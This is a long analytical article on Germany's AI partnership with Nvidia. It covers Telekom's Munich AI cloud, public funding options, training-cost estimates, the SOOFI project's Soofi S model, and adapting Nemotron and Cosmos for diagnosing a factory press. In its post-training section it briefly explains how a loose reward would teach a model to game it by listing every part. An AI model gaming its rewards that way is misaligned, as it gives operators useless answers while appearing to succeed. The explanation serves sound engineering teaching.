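Huang's warning that Germany has no other chance is even less certain. Companies that start early do gain experience and collect data that latecomers lack. But latecomers can catch up, as China did with robots, going from fewer than Germany to seven times as many in eleven years. A company that adopts AI next year will also start with better and probably cheaper models than one that began last year. Waiting does have drawbacks, and Germany's competitors may well take advantage of the delay, but Huang has offered no evidence that Germany would lose its chance for good.

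### Huang's interest

Huang's company sells products meant to fix the problem he describes. In the Berlin speech where he urged Europe to get going, he also presented a ready-made Nvidia computing centre, delivered in a box like a shipping container, which he said cuts the time to set up a data centre from months to days. Nvidia's investments in Germany also stand to gain if German companies buy more AI.

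Nvidia sells chips, which is a reason to check Huang's claim but doesn't make it false. Figures from Epoch AI and Stanford, which don't sell chips, support him on computing, models and investment.

Huang's commercial interest shows in his emphasis on a shortage of computing power, which Nvidia can fix. Nvidia can do little about grid connections, and a container that takes days to install is of limited use to a customer who must wait seven years for electricity. Germany's strength in conventional robots, which would have complicated his warning, didn't come up in the interview. Buyers have most reason to be careful about the urgency, because customers who believe this is their last chance will haggle less.

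### German views

Several German bodies share Huang's concern. The Commission of Experts for Research and Innovation, a panel of mostly economists that advises the federal government, warned in 2024 that Germany and the EU trailed the United States and China in AI. Bitkom has complained for years that Germany is losing ground in data centres. It has an interest too, since its members include companies that build and run data centres.

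German business leaders disagree mainly about what the country lacks. Jeannette zu Fürstenberg, president of General Catalyst, which invests in AI companies, told ABC News before Huang's speech that "the big bottleneck is compute." Roland Busch, the chief executive of Siemens, took nearly the opposite view in a July 2025 interview with the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung*. He said Europe had a wealth of data and was held back more by the difficulty of using it than by a lack of computing capacity. In the same interview, Christian Klein, who runs SAP, warned against simply copying America's spending on infrastructure. Busch and Klein both wanted the EU to rewrite its AI rules, so on regulation they are closer to Huang than to his critics.

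These people's views also match their business interests. Zu Fürstenberg's start-ups need chips, while Siemens and SAP sell industrial and business software and would profit from freer use of data. Their views are compatible if they have different tasks in mind. A start-up that trains a large model from scratch may need thousands of chips for months, and Germany is short of capacity for that. A manufacturer that adapts an existing model to its own machines needs far fewer chips, but it can't begin without good data.

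Busch's diagnosis fits the partnership better because the government wants to begin with existing models, possibly Nvidia's own. Even if Germany closed much of the gap in data centres, it could still have only one company in twenty using AI in its production.

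## Paying for the work and finding the computing power

The declaration gives no sum, so the only figure for public funding comes from *Handelsblatt*. Even the lower end of its range would buy far more computing than a manufacturer needs to adapt an existing model. Unused chips may be harder to find than money, because Deutsche Telekom's data centre in Munich is already full.

### The reported sum

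*Handelsblatt* reported on 15 October that the government was ready to invest a three-digit number of millions, or between €100 million and €999 million. According to EconoTimes, the newspaper expected Berlin to cover computing capacity and model training through Telekom's cloud. *Bericht* (2026), a news item from the same day, qualifies the plan with "apparently".

The confirmation from government circles the next day covered the planned cooperation, but in Knauth's *Chips* the sum still rests on *Handelsblatt* alone.

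After the signing, some coverage made the figure look firmer than it was. Realtid's *Tyskland satsar på AI med Nvidia* (2026), a report from the Swedish news agency TT, says the financial details aren't public and credits the sum to *Handelsblatt*, but its summary line states as fact that Germany is investing hundreds of millions. Hintze's *Nvidia-Deal mit Bundesregierung* also opens with a three-digit sum, then reports that the government gave no figures.

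The money could come from the Hightech Agenda, although Knauth's *Chips* gives no amount for the agenda's investment funds and doesn't link them to Nvidia. A large new programme would normally have its own line in the 2027 budget of the economy or research ministry. The ministries could also pay for the work from an existing AI line, and outsiders would then first learn of it from a call for proposals. If neither a budget line nor a call has appeared by summer 2027, when the cabinet usually agrees the draft 2028 budget, the money is probably not coming soon.

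### The Industrial AI Cloud

Telekom operates the Industrial AI Cloud in the underground levels of a former bank building in Munich's Tucherpark. It built the site with the data-centre company Polarise and Nvidia, which supplied the equipment. In *AI sovereignty for Germany and Europe*, Schindera calls it a one-billion-euro partnership, a figure that doesn't show how much each partner paid. He says the site has up to 10,000 Nvidia Blackwell GPUs and about 20 petabytes of storage, and he expected it to raise Germany's AI computing power by around 50%.

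Telekom had planned to open its Munich data center in January 2026 and officially opened it in February. At the presentation in November 2025, Telekom's chief executive, Tim Höttges, spoke of "testing the waters", according to heise's *Telekom data center with 10,000 Nvidia GPUs being built in Munich*. He didn't yet know whether enough German companies would pay.

Ferri Abolhassan, who runs Telekom's subsidiary T-Systems, told reporters on 9 November 2026, "We are sold out," as Bernhard reports in *Ausverkauft*. The users include Siemens, Daimler Truck, Agile Robots, the chemical-park operator Currenta and the robot software company Wandelbots. SOOFI, the federally funded project for open language models, also trains its models there. Abolhassan said that Daimler Truck now needs less than a day to test new vehicle functions, down from seven. Bernhard's list is incomplete and does not include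 Mercedes-Benz or BMW, which NVIDIA presented as future users in 2025.

"Sold out" is Telekom's own description, and it doesn't show how much of the demand comes from the public sector. At least SOOFI's share depends on federal money. Abolhassan admitted that one of the site's two classes of chip is harder to sell. Customers mainly want the powerful Blackwell chips that suit large training runs.

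Telekom is now expanding the site for just under €250 million. *Telekom verdoppelt KI-Rechenleistung in München* (2026) describes the expansion as a doubling of AI computing power, and Bernhard specifies that the number of high-performance chips will double. But La Rocco, in *Telekom × Nvidia*, reports that the servers' power demand will rise only from 12 to 20 megawatts. The new B300 chips use more electricity than the ones already there, so Telekom can hardly be adding another 10,000 of them. It may be doubling only the number of its more powerful chips. Telekom gave neither a chip count nor a schedule, so the ministries can't yet know how much computing capacity the expansion will leave for them.

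The site's stated speed of 0.5 exaflops is little help because Schindera doesn't give the number format, and a chip's speed depends heavily on how many bits it uses for each number. An exaflop is a billion billion calculations per second. Scientific simulations often need 64-bit numbers, while AI training mostly gets by with 16 or 8 bits and runs much faster. By Nvidia's specifications, one B200, the main Blackwell chip in Munich, performs about 2.25 × 10^15 operations per second with 16-bit numbers. About 220 of them would reach 0.5 exaflops, so Telekom must mean a more precise format. The best guess is 64 bits, the standard in supercomputer rankings, because 10,000 B200s would reach about 0.4 exaflops at that precision.

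### Germany's bid for an EU gigafactory

The European Union uses the term "AI gigafactory" for a data centre with around 100,000 advanced AI chips, roughly ten times as many as in the first stage in Munich. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it wanted to support four of them, and in April raised the number to as many as five. Germany's governing parties want at least one.

Early statements did not clearly distinguish the two projects. According to heise online, the government said in June 2025 that Nvidia would build at least one gigafactory in Germany as part of the industrial cloud initiative. Langkamp's *AI Turbo for Gigafactories* presented the cloud as a step towards one. By November, Telekom stressed that the Munich project was independent of the EU programme, and Schindera called it a "speedboat" for companies that wanted to start at once.

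As of 9 November 2026, Telekom had not decided whether to invest in a gigafactory. Höttges said he would prefer to build in Bavaria but that many issues remained open, and he gave no fixed timetable. Other German companies are also interested, including the web host Ionos and the Schwarz Group, which owns the supermarket chain Lidl. Both submitted their own expressions of interest in 2025.

Höttges objects mainly to the terms of the EU's call for bids. Bernhard reports that Höttges had expected 30 to 35% utilisation, but said that this applied only to the computing part and came to 10 to 15% at most. He presumably meant use guaranteed by the public sector, since no company would plan a data centre that was 85% empty. He also complained that operators must reserve 60% of capacity for the public sector. If public bodies used only 15% of the site, another 45% would sit idle at the operator's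 expense. He said Telekom's investors could not finance that at the moment.

He was bargaining in public, and a company that wants better terms has reason to call the current ones unworkable. Still, his complaint fits what Abolhassan said about Munich. Abolhassan thinks money, land and even electricity are available, but that it is hard to find enough customers to keep the machines busy, and a gigafactory would need about ten times as many customers as Munich.

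None of this will help the partnership soon. Even if Telekom decided to build now, the partnership would have to train its first models on existing machines in Munich, at public supercomputing centres such as Jülich, or in commercial clouds.

### The price of a training run

The number of operations needed to train a language model is roughly 6 × active parameters × tokens. Tokens are the words or parts of words the model processes, and parameters are the numbers in its weights. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per active parameter to make a prediction and about four more to correct the parameters.

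SOOFI's first model is a realistic size for a German project. Hintze reports that it has 30 billion parameters and that the developers trained it on about 27 trillion tokens. If training used every parameter for every token, it would take about 4.9 × 10^24 operations (6 × 30 billion × 27 trillion). A GPU that sustains 10^15 operations per second would need 1.35 million hours. With 8,000 such GPUs, the run would take about seven days, and at €3 per GPU-hour it would cost about €4 million.

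The assumed speed, 44% of a B200's nominal 16-bit speed, is slightly optimistic. Figures that the Chinese company DeepSeek published for its V3 model imply about 35% on an older chip. At 35%, the run would cost about €5 million.

Telekom and its partners spent about €1 billion on up to 10,000 GPUs, or about €100,000 each. If customers rent each GPU for 80% of the time over five years, Telekom must charge about €2.85 an hour to recover the investment, before paying for electricity and staff. A price of €3 an hour is therefore close to cost, and a sold-out operator can charge more. At €5 an hour, the same run would cost just under €7 million.

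The number of GPUs affects only how long the run takes. Munich's first stage probably has fewer than 8,000 B200s, because that many would draw about 14 megawatts at full load and the servers there have had only 12 available. With 4,000, the run would take two weeks and cost the same.

The cost falls steeply if only part of the model is active at a time. In a "mixture of experts", the developer divides much of the network into blocks, and a small component routes each token through a few of them. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano, for instance, has about 30 billion parameters but uses about 3 billion at a time. The table covers several cases at the same speed and price. The last row is for a simple form of post-training on 100 billion tokens of technical text.

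| Active parameters | Tokens | GPU-hours | Time on 8,000 GPUs | Cost at €3 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 billion | 27 trillion | 1,350,000 | 7 days | €4 million |
| 10 billion | 27 trillion | 450,000 | 2.3 days | €1.4 million |
| 3 billion | 27 trillion | 135,000 | 17 hours | €0.4 million |
| 30 billion | 100 billion | 5,000 | 38 minutes | €15,000 |

A mixture of experts saves less than the table shows, because the chips spend more time passing data to each other. But even at half the efficiency, the model with 3 billion active parameters would cost less than €1 million to train.

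€100 million would buy about 33 million GPU-hours, equivalent to running 8,000 GPUs for nearly six months. That is enough for some 25 runs of the largest kind in the table. If the partners only want to adapt Nvidia's language models to German factories, they don't need to spend hundreds of millions of euros on computing.

Nvidia trained its first Cosmos world models, which learn from video, on 10,000 GPUs of an older type over three months. At €2 per GPU-hour, those roughly 22 million GPU-hours would cost more than €40 million. If the German government wanted to build such a model from scratch instead of adapting one, the sum in *Handelsblatt* would begin to look reasonable.

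A larger run would also bring legal duties. Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risks once its training takes more than 10^25 operations, and the developer must then assess and reduce them. On the assumptions above, reaching that threshold would cost about €8 million.

### Costs beyond the final run

The final training run is often a small part of the cost of developing a model. Developers first train many smaller models to find out which data and settings work. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024, and that most of it went to experiments and other work outside the final runs of released models. A German project that starts from a finished model can skip some of these experiments, but it will still have to test how much factory data it can add before the model gets worse at other tasks.

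Hardware also fails. When Meta trained the largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 GPUs in 2024, the job was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. Meta's engineers had automated most of the restarts and lost less than a tenth of the training time. A team that had never run a job of this size would probably lose more, and it would still have to pay for the chips while they sat idle.

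Staff can easily cost more than the chips. Fifty engineers at €120,000 each, including social contributions, cost €6 million a year, more than the €4 million run. Preparing the data also costs money, because someone at each company has to find the old machine logs, remove customers' names and explain the error codes.

Robots add costs that a language model doesn't have. People often teach a robot arm by steering it through a task thousands of times while cameras record. If a project wanted 100,000 hours of recordings and paid €50 an hour, the labour would cost €5 million, and with 50 robots working eight hours a day it would take 250 working days. More GPUs would not shorten the recording. Simulation can replace part of it, but the finished model still needs trials on real machines, where a mistake may damage a workpiece or injure someone.

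### Ways to spend public money

The ministries could give grants to a consortium of manufacturers and research institutes, which is the usual method in Germany. EU state-aid rules generally let a government pay up to half of a company's costs for industrial research. Smaller firms can get more, and so can projects that publish their results widely, which favours open models. Research institutes can receive full funding for independent, non-commercial work.

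Germany can normally give such grants of up to €35 million per company and project without asking the Commission first. If a dozen companies shared €100 million equally, each would get about €8 million, so the limit should not be a problem. But the current exemption expires at the end of 2026, so a programme that starts in 2027 may face a different limit.

Companies may take public grants for work they would have done anyway. Siemens was already developing factory AI with Nvidia before the declaration. The rules forbid aid for a project that has already begun, but a large company can usually describe the next stage as a new project.

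Vouchers for computing time would suit smaller firms better. Under the EU's exemption for minor aid, a government may give any company up to €300,000 over three years. At €3 an hour, that buys 100,000 GPU-hours, with which a gearbox maker could repeat the post-training in the last row of the table twenty times. To avoid favouring Telekom, the state would have to let firms spend the vouchers with any suitable provider.

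Most of these firms will need more than computing time. Abolhassan himself said it is not so simple to take "some foundation model" and build an industrial application with it, and that smaller companies need advice. A voucher that also paid for a few weeks of an engineer's time would probably help them more than one that covered only computing time.

The state could also buy capacity in bulk and assign it to projects, which is closest to the plan in *Handelsblatt*. But for most services worth more than about €140,000, the ministries must invite bids from across the EU, and they may not demand a particular brand of chip without good reason.

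*KI-Cloud und GovTech* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes a recent purchase of this kind. The digital ministry wanted an AI cloud for the federal administration, worth up to €249.6 million over up to four years. Eleven bidders asked to take part and six made offers. The ministry chose Telekom's subsidiary T-Systems and the IT company SVA, and the contract dates from 19 May 2026. T-Systems can evidently win such a tender in open competition, so a fair procedure need not rule out the Munich site. But the procedure does take months, as the notice for this one appeared in 2025.

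That contract is unrelated to the Nvidia partnership, and so is a separate €250 million cloud contract that a subsidiary of the association GovTech Deutschland awarded in April. Telekom's expansion in Munich costs almost the same, so a headline about a quarter of a billion euros for AI could refer to any of the three.

Buying in bulk made more sense in June 2025, when the government offered to be an anchor customer for a data centre that might have stood half empty. Now that Munich is full, a large public order could push out the manufacturers the partnership is meant to help, at least until Telekom installs more chips. The state would also have to pay for any hours its projects didn't use. It seems better to start with grants and vouchers, and to buy in bulk only once a consortium has a specific large model to train.

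### Subsidies that end up with Nvidia

One objection to all three methods is that German taxpayers would be subsidising Nvidia, one of the world's richest companies. If the state rents computing time in Munich, it pays Telekom, which has already bought its first chips. But the site is full, so extra demand leads Telekom to order more chips from Nvidia.

How much Nvidia receives depends on how much of the budget goes on computing. If the ministries spent €40 million out of €100 million that way, and 60% of it eventually paid for Nvidia's chips, servers and networking, Nvidia would receive €24 million. Its data-centre business takes in that much in about 40 minutes, so the money can hardly be its motive. The company gains more if a few hundred German engineers learn to build on its software and later buy its chips for their employers.

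Supporters can fairly reply that research funding often pays for foreign equipment. A university that buys a Japanese electron microscope is hardly subsidising Japan if it needs the microscope and pays a normal price. If €100 million produced open models that thousands of manufacturers used, Nvidia's €24 million would be an ordinary cost of the work.

They can also point to what Hintze says Nvidia is contributing besides the chips: engineers, software and technical knowledge. Nvidia's investments in German start-ups are a weaker argument, because it gets shares in return and the start-ups may well spend part of the money on its chips.

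The ministries could settle much of this in the grant agreements by asking Nvidia to state how many engineers it will send, for how long, and what discount it will give on computing. If the company commits to little, Germany can still download Nvidia's open models for free and hire its own engineers.

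## Building industrial models from Nvidia's open ones

Turning an open model into a factory tool takes six steps. Engineers choose a base model, collect and clean data, post-train the model, test it on cases it hasn't seen, shrink it to run on machines on site, and publish the result. Nvidia's models help most with the first step. German manufacturers would have to supply much of what the other steps require, especially good records and a hard test.

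Suppose a hydraulic press in a door-hinge factory stops mid-stroke. The control panel shows a ram-position alarm, which could mean a sticking valve, a worn seal or a loose sensor. The technician has a 900-page manual, several thousand log entries from that shift and ten years of repair notes. A useful model would process all of these and rank the valve as the most likely cause, because the oil had been getting hotter for 40 minutes before the stop. It would also cite the manual page that explains how to test the valve.

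### Choosing a base model: Nemotron

The press needs a model that reads text, so Nemotron would suit it better than Cosmos. Nvidia describes the newest versions in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026). Lightning handles only text, while Super also takes video and images, such as a photograph of a leaking seal. The largest model, from *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), belongs to the previous generation. All three are mixture-of-experts models that use only about a tenth of their parameters for each token.

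| Model | Parameters | Active per token | Memory at 16 bits | Memory at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 30 billion | 3 billion | 60 GB | 15 GB |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super | 120 billion | 12 billion | 240 GB | 60 GB |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 550 billion | 55 billion | 1,100 GB | 275 GB |

The memory figures are the number of parameters multiplied by the bits used to store each one. A computer has to hold all the weights in memory even though it uses only a small share of them at a time. Lightning could therefore run on one good workstation card once compressed, while Ultra needs a server with several data-centre GPUs.

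Nemotron's design helps with long logs. In a standard transformer language model, attention layers compare each new token with all the earlier ones, so the memory they need grows with the length of the text. Nemotron replaces most of these layers with Mamba layers, which update a fixed-size summary with each token. It keeps a few attention layers so that it can still look up an exact alarm code from hours earlier.

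Nvidia publishes Nemotron 3.5 in base and post-trained versions, along with training data and recipes. Most manufacturers should start with the post-trained version because it already answers questions and uses software tools, while the base version only continues text. For the Nemotron 3 generation, Nvidia promised to release all the training data it had the right to redistribute, which implies that some stays private.

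The main choice at this step is the model's size. A model that is too small would give fluent but generic advice, such as checking the oil level, and miss the link between the temperature in the log and the valve in the manual. One that is too large would answer well but slowly, or cost more than the stoppages it prevents. Engineers can find a suitable size by testing several models on the same 50 past stoppages before training any of them.

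Published scores are a poor substitute for that trial. Super solves 51.78% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a test of repairing real software, and beats Ultra, an older model with more than four times as many active parameters. But Nvidia's headline comparisons cover coding, mathematics, science, images, long documents and chat, and none of these closely resembles finding a fault in a press.

### SOOFI's German model

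Germany already has its own language model to compare with Nemotron, developed in a project called SOOFI. The KI Bundesverband, an association of German AI companies, coordinates the project, and the economy ministry funds it. Hintze puts the federal grant at €20 million. The partners include two Fraunhofer institutes (IAIS and IIS), the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI), the L3S Research Center in Hannover, the universities of Darmstadt and Würzburg, the Berliner Hochschule für Technik and the start-ups Ellamind and Merantix Momentum.

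*A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026) presents the project's first model, Soofi S, which has 31.6 billion parameters and uses 3.2 billion at a time. The team used the architecture of Nvidia's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) unchanged, but trained its own weights from scratch rather than starting from Nvidia's.

The training ran from 24 March to 13 May 2026 on up to 512 Nvidia B200 chips in Munich, according to the project's summary of *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English*. *AI made in Germany* (2026), an article on the official portal deutschland.de, gives up to 1,024 chips, but the team's own figure is safer. The Decoder's *German AI consortium releases Soofi S, an open 30B model* reports a total of about 253,000 GPU-hours. At €3 an hour, that would cost roughly €760,000, or under 4% of the grant.

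The main difference from Nemotron is the larger share of German text in the training data. The team raised the German share of its 27 trillion training tokens from 7.2% in the first phase to 15.3% in the second. In Nvidia's reference recipe, all non-English languages together make up about 5%. SOOFI's sources include 193 million commercially licensed newspaper articles from 916 German publications.

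This seems to have worked. Soofi S scored 15.1 points higher on a German proficiency test than the Nemotron model with the same architecture. It also beat every other fully open model in the comparison on the combined German and English scores, including the 70-billion-parameter Swiss model Apertus. "Fully open" means that the developers disclose their data as well as their weights, which rules out most of the strongest competitors. On German competition mathematics, Soofi S scored 56, while Qwen3.5 35B-A3B, a model of similar size from the Chinese company Alibaba, scored 76.5.

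Soofi S has one weakness that would matter a great deal for the press. When asked to find the most frequent words in texts longer than 32,000 tokens, it succeeded only about 3% of the time, while the comparable Nemotron succeeded 60–64% of the time. A technician who asks which alarms came up most often last month is giving the model much the same task. The team attributes the weakness to a lack of training examples for such tasks, so post-training could probably fix it, and an ordinary program can count the alarms instead.

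After the release, outsiders found rephrased questions from GPQA, a science test that the team had used to evaluate the model, in the published training data. GPQA's publishers had labeled all its questions "train", so SOOFI's software mistakenly treated them as training data. An early claim that Soofi S beat its Nemotron counterpart by 9.6 points on part of GPQA is therefore worthless as evidence. The team dropped GPQA from its evaluation and recalculated the results for all the models, and the ranking stayed the same.

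Nobody on the team noticed the error during training, because the model's GPQA score rose from 32.3 to 43.4 at a pace that looked normal. Nicolas Flores-Herr of Fraunhofer IAIS argues that the discovery shows the value of openness. He has a point, because the error would probably still be in the results if the team had published only the weights.

Other critics said the team had trained the model for too long. In 2022 researchers at Google DeepMind found that training on about 20 tokens per parameter was the best use of a fixed training budget. Soofi S was trained on roughly 850 per parameter, or more than 8,000 per active parameter. Michael Fromm, one of the project's technical leaders, replied that the old rule doesn't apply to mixtures of experts, and that Nvidia itself had trained on up to 25 trillion tokens. The rule also ignores the cost of running the finished model, and a manufacturer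 that will use a small model every day benefits from the extra training.

The published scores for Soofi S cover language, knowledge, mathematics and code, so they don't measure how well it works in a factory. The Soofi consortium lists technical documents and code among the model's intended uses and has been looking for companies to test it. Sources date the release differently because it was gradual. The consortium announced the model in June and published the report and base weights in July, with access on request, while Hintze dates the presentation to August. The versions for dialogue and reasoning, which a technician would need, were still in beta testing in late July.

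SOOFI's funding ended in summer 2026, when a larger model, Soofi L, was already in training. Hintze reports that the project is to continue under the partnership with Nvidia and develop more models. That would be a sensible use of an experienced team, but the public announcements of the declaration don't mention SOOFI, and the continuation remains unconfirmed until a ministry publishes a new grant.

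### Cleaning the repair records

For the press, each training example would pair a log with the repair that fixed the fault. Getting companies to hand over such records is a separate problem, and the records also need a lot of work. A typical note might be "valve replaced, OK", even though the press stopped again the next morning. Another might list three new parts when only one was needed.

The main choice is therefore what to count as a correct answer. A model trained on all the notes would learn which parts technicians tend to replace. To teach it which repairs fix faults, the engineers could count a repair as successful only if the press then ran for 200 hours without the same alarm, though this would remove many examples, perhaps half.

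With a bad choice, the model would recommend the same popular part whatever the log contains. Engineers can check for this by attaching the wrong log to a question. If the answer stays the same, the model isn't using the log.

When real examples are scarce, a larger model can write artificial ones. Nvidia did this on a huge scale for Indian languages in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning*. An open Google model translated English documents, compared each translation with its source and scored it from 0 to 100. Nvidia kept translations that scored at least 75 and had the model rewrite the others. Nvidia acknowledges that a model may favour its own translations when it scores them. If a German project generated practice questions from manuals for industrial presses in this way, it would need mechanics to check a sample.

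### Post-training

Before doing any training, engineers should try retrieval, in which a search program finds the relevant pages of the manual and gives them to the model with the question. Retrieval suits facts that change. When the press maker issues a new manual, someone replaces a file, whereas a model trained on the old manual would need retraining.

Training is better for skills and habits, such as reading a particular controller's log format or understanding the abbreviations in the repair notes. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from logs labeled with the right diagnosis. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts and a program rewards the good ones. For the press, the program could give one point if the model's first suggestion matches the part that fixed the fault. If it instead gave a point whenever the right part appeared anywhere in the answer, the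 model would soon learn to list every part in the press.

Engineers rarely need to change all the weights. With low-rank adaptation, they leave a table of weights W unchanged and train two smaller tables, B and A, whose product is added to it, so the model uses W + BA. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. B could have 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and A could have 16 rows and 4,096 columns, which leaves about 131,000 numbers to train, less than 1% of the original. Each plant could keep a correction for its own presses and share the base model with everyone else.

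Too much training on a narrow subject makes a model forget other things, and this happened with Nvidia's Super. Nvidia trained it on 65 billion tokens of software engineering work, which raised its score on one test of repairing software from 48.4% to 61.8%. But the model became much worse at handling very long texts, which a company testing only its software skills would have missed. It scored 33.5 on a test that uses up to a million tokens. Another 9 billion tokens of training raised that score to 81.0.

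The usual way to keep a model from losing existing skills is to mix in older training data. When Nvidia improved Super's ability in Indian languages, only 10% of the 100 billion tokens were new, and the rest came from the previous training mixture. Scores on five Indian-language tests rose by 5 to 10 points, and Nvidia found no losses in English. Super is already better at German, so similar training on German technical text would probably improve it less.

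*Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes a much smaller adaptation of the earlier Nemotron 3 Super for British and Welsh use. Its data came to about 712 million tokens, some 84% of which recorded a model working in a computer terminal. Only about 46 million tokens were Welsh laws, parliamentary proceedings and conversations. An industry association could gather that much text, because a thousand long machine manuals could easily contain it.

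### Testing on stoppages the model hasn't seen

The test set should contain stoppages that the engineers kept out of the training data. The main choice is how to separate the two, and holding back whole presses and the most recent six months is much better than splitting the cases at random. If the same valve jammed on Monday and again on Tuesday, a random split could put Monday's case in the training data and Tuesday's in the test set, and the model could pass by reproducing Monday's answer. A model that scores 90% on a random split and 60% on an unfamiliar press has mostly memorised its training cases.

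The test also has to be large enough to distinguish between similar models. If a model is right about 160 of 200 stoppages, it scores 80%, with a margin of error of about 5.5 percentage points, so engineers couldn't tell it apart from a rival that scored 83%. A single plant may not have 200 well-documented stoppages, so a shared test would be among the most useful things a group of manufacturers could build.

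The test should then compare the model with something simple, such as a table that lists the most common fix for each alarm. If the table is right 65% of the time and the model 68%, the project has achieved little. The test should also account for how serious each mistake is. An unnecessary sensor check takes ten minutes, while advice to reach under a raised ram could kill someone. The test needs cases in which the right answer is to lock the machine and call the manufacturer, and the model should have to get all of them right.

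SOOFI's accident with GPQA shows why somebody should keep part of the test secret. After the public test failed, Ellamind's test questions, which the model could not have seen, confirmed the overall results. The partnership could have an institute that builds no models keep the secret questions.

### Shrinking and publishing

Many plants will want to run the model on a computer near the press, because connections fail and some logs are confidential. The main way to shrink a model is quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer bits. Nvidia reduced Super from 16 bits to a 4-bit format that its newer chips can process directly. Across 36 tests, the smaller version kept a median of 99.62% of the original's score, and in one realistic workload it produced text 2.43 times as fast.

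The median can hide a large loss on a few of those tests, and a factory may depend on the ability that got worse. The shrunken model for the press could still write excellent German but confuse alarm 417 with alarm 471, so engineers have to repeat the whole test on it.

A German project could also use a smaller model from the outset. Nvidia made Lightning by distillation. Over a trillion tokens, Lightning learned to imitate the older Nemotron 3 Super's probabilities for the next token, as well as to predict the correct one. A German project could similarly use a large model to teach a small one about presses. *英伟达发布 Nemotron 4 Super 开源模型* (杨, 2026) reports that Nvidia plans to release Nemotron 3.5 Decision, an 8-billion-parameter model that sorts requests, in mid-December. It could pass routine alarms to a small model on site and difficult ones to a larger model or a person.

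The project must choose whether to publish only the model's weights or also the data, training code and test results. SOOFI published enough for others to reconstruct about 99% of its training mixture. Manufacturers are unlikely to allow that for their repair records. Even the weights alone can reveal secrets, since models sometimes repeat rare passages from their training data word for word. If a customer's name appeared in an answer at a competitor's plant, the project would quickly lose its partners. A reasonable compromise would be to publish a general model trained only on cleared records and let each company keep its own low-rank correction private.

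### Cosmos and the robot at the press

A text model can explain why the press stopped, but a robot that loads steel sheets into the press needs a policy, which is a model that turns camera images into movements. Cosmos can help train and test one.

Niket Agarwal and colleagues at Nvidia introduced Cosmos in January 2025 in *Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI*. Their models predicted how a video would continue. They reported that objects could vanish after leaving the picture, that the models were unreliable where things touch each other, and that convincing videos could still violate gravity. A press depends on such contact because a gripper has to lift an oily sheet and set it against a metal stop.

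*Cosmos 3* (2026) describes the current generation. The model first turns video into tokens, because a video has far too many pixels to handle one by one. A separate network, the encoder, gives the first frame its own time step and compresses every four frames after that into one. Within each time step, it compresses each square of 32 by 32 pixels into one token. Four seconds of video at 24 frames a second, with 1,280 by 704 pixels per frame, would contain 97 frames and about 87 million pixels. The encoder would turn them into 25 time steps of 880 tokens each, or 22,000 tokens in all.

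To predict what happens next, Cosmos 3 starts with random noise in place of the future tokens and removes it in many small steps. Each step uses the earlier frames, any written instructions and the robot's planned movements. A decoder then turns the cleaned tokens back into pictures. Cosmos 3 also represents movements as tokens, mainly as changes in the gripper's position and angle. Different robots can share this description, so the model can learn from many kinds of robot.

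The basic version works on a whole clip at once, so earlier frames can depend on later ones, which makes it unsuitable for a robot that has to react as things happen. *Interactive World Simulation with Cosmos for Physical AI* (2026), Nvidia's November report, describes a modified model that produces video in short chunks, each depending only on the past. The policy chooses a movement based on the latest frames, Cosmos predicts the result, and the policy chooses again.

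Engineers can use these predictions in at least three ways. They can generate extra training videos, for instance of the same sheet in morning light, in neon light or with more oil on it. They can post-train Cosmos to output movements, which makes it the policy. Or they can train a finished policy further on predicted scenes, where a collision does no damage.

Nvidia has measured progress on several of these. It post-trained the smaller Cosmos 3 model on DROID, a collection of recordings in which people steer robot arms through everyday tasks. The resulting model scored 39.7 on Nvidia's test of robot control, against 28.1 for π0.5, an open model from the American company Physical Intelligence. At the time, it also ranked first on RoboArena, where several laboratories compare policies on real robots. Cosmos 3 scored 26.0 at predicting how a scene responds to a robot's movements, against 23.0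 for the specialised model Ctrl-World. The larger Cosmos 3 scored 57.8 on questions about robot scenes, slightly below the 58.2 scored by Google's closed Gemini 3.1 Pro.

These are strong results for a model that anyone can download, but the DROID recordings mostly show ordinary objects in homes and laboratories. A press shop has reflective metal and oil mist. Its cycle time is only a few seconds, so a robot that dropped one sheet in fifty would often interrupt production.

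Errors also accumulate in long predictions. If each chunk covers four frames at 24 frames a second, a 30-second loading cycle takes 180 chunks. Even if each chunk had only an independent 1% chance of containing a physically impossible event, just about 16% of the predicted cycles would contain none (0.99^180). Nvidia trains the interactive version to continue from its own imperfect frames, which should reduce this accumulation.

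The main choice for a German robot project is how much of the physics to leave to Cosmos. With one of the November models, a conventional simulator can track each object's position while Cosmos makes the simulator's crude images look real. The sheet then can't pass through the gripper unless the simulator has an error. But an engineer has to enter the friction of an oily sheet by hand, and a wrong value makes the robot's practice misleading in a different way.

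Either kind of mistake shows up when the policy runs on the real machine. If policy A loads 95% of sheets correctly in simulation and policy B 85%, but on the real press A manages 60% and B 75%, the simulated scores favour the wrong policy, and more training in that simulation could make things worse. Engineers should compare several policies in both settings before relying on the simulated scores. Nvidia says in *Interactive World Simulation with Cosmos for Physical AI* that its tests cover picture quality, response to controls and speed, and that the simulator's usefulness for driving a policy needs separate validation.

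### Nvidia's models, other open models or a fresh start

Adapting Nvidia's models is the quickest way to begin, because they come with recipes and much of their data, and Nvidia's engineers know them well. The case is especially strong for robots, because Cosmos combines video, language and movement in one open model. On 1 December Nvidia announced GR00T 2, a robot model that builds on Cosmos and learns skills from human demonstrations.

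For text, other open models deserve equal testing alongside Nvidia's. *Nvidia's Nemotron Goes Big*, a commentary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, counts Chinese models such as Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.5 and DeepSeek V4 as the most capable recent open models for building agents. Nvidia's advantage is more often speed. On its own chips, Nvidia measured Nemotron 3.5 Super at 2.34 times the output of a Qwen3.5 model of similar size. But a technician diagnosing a stopped press would notice a wrong answer much more than a few seconds' delay.

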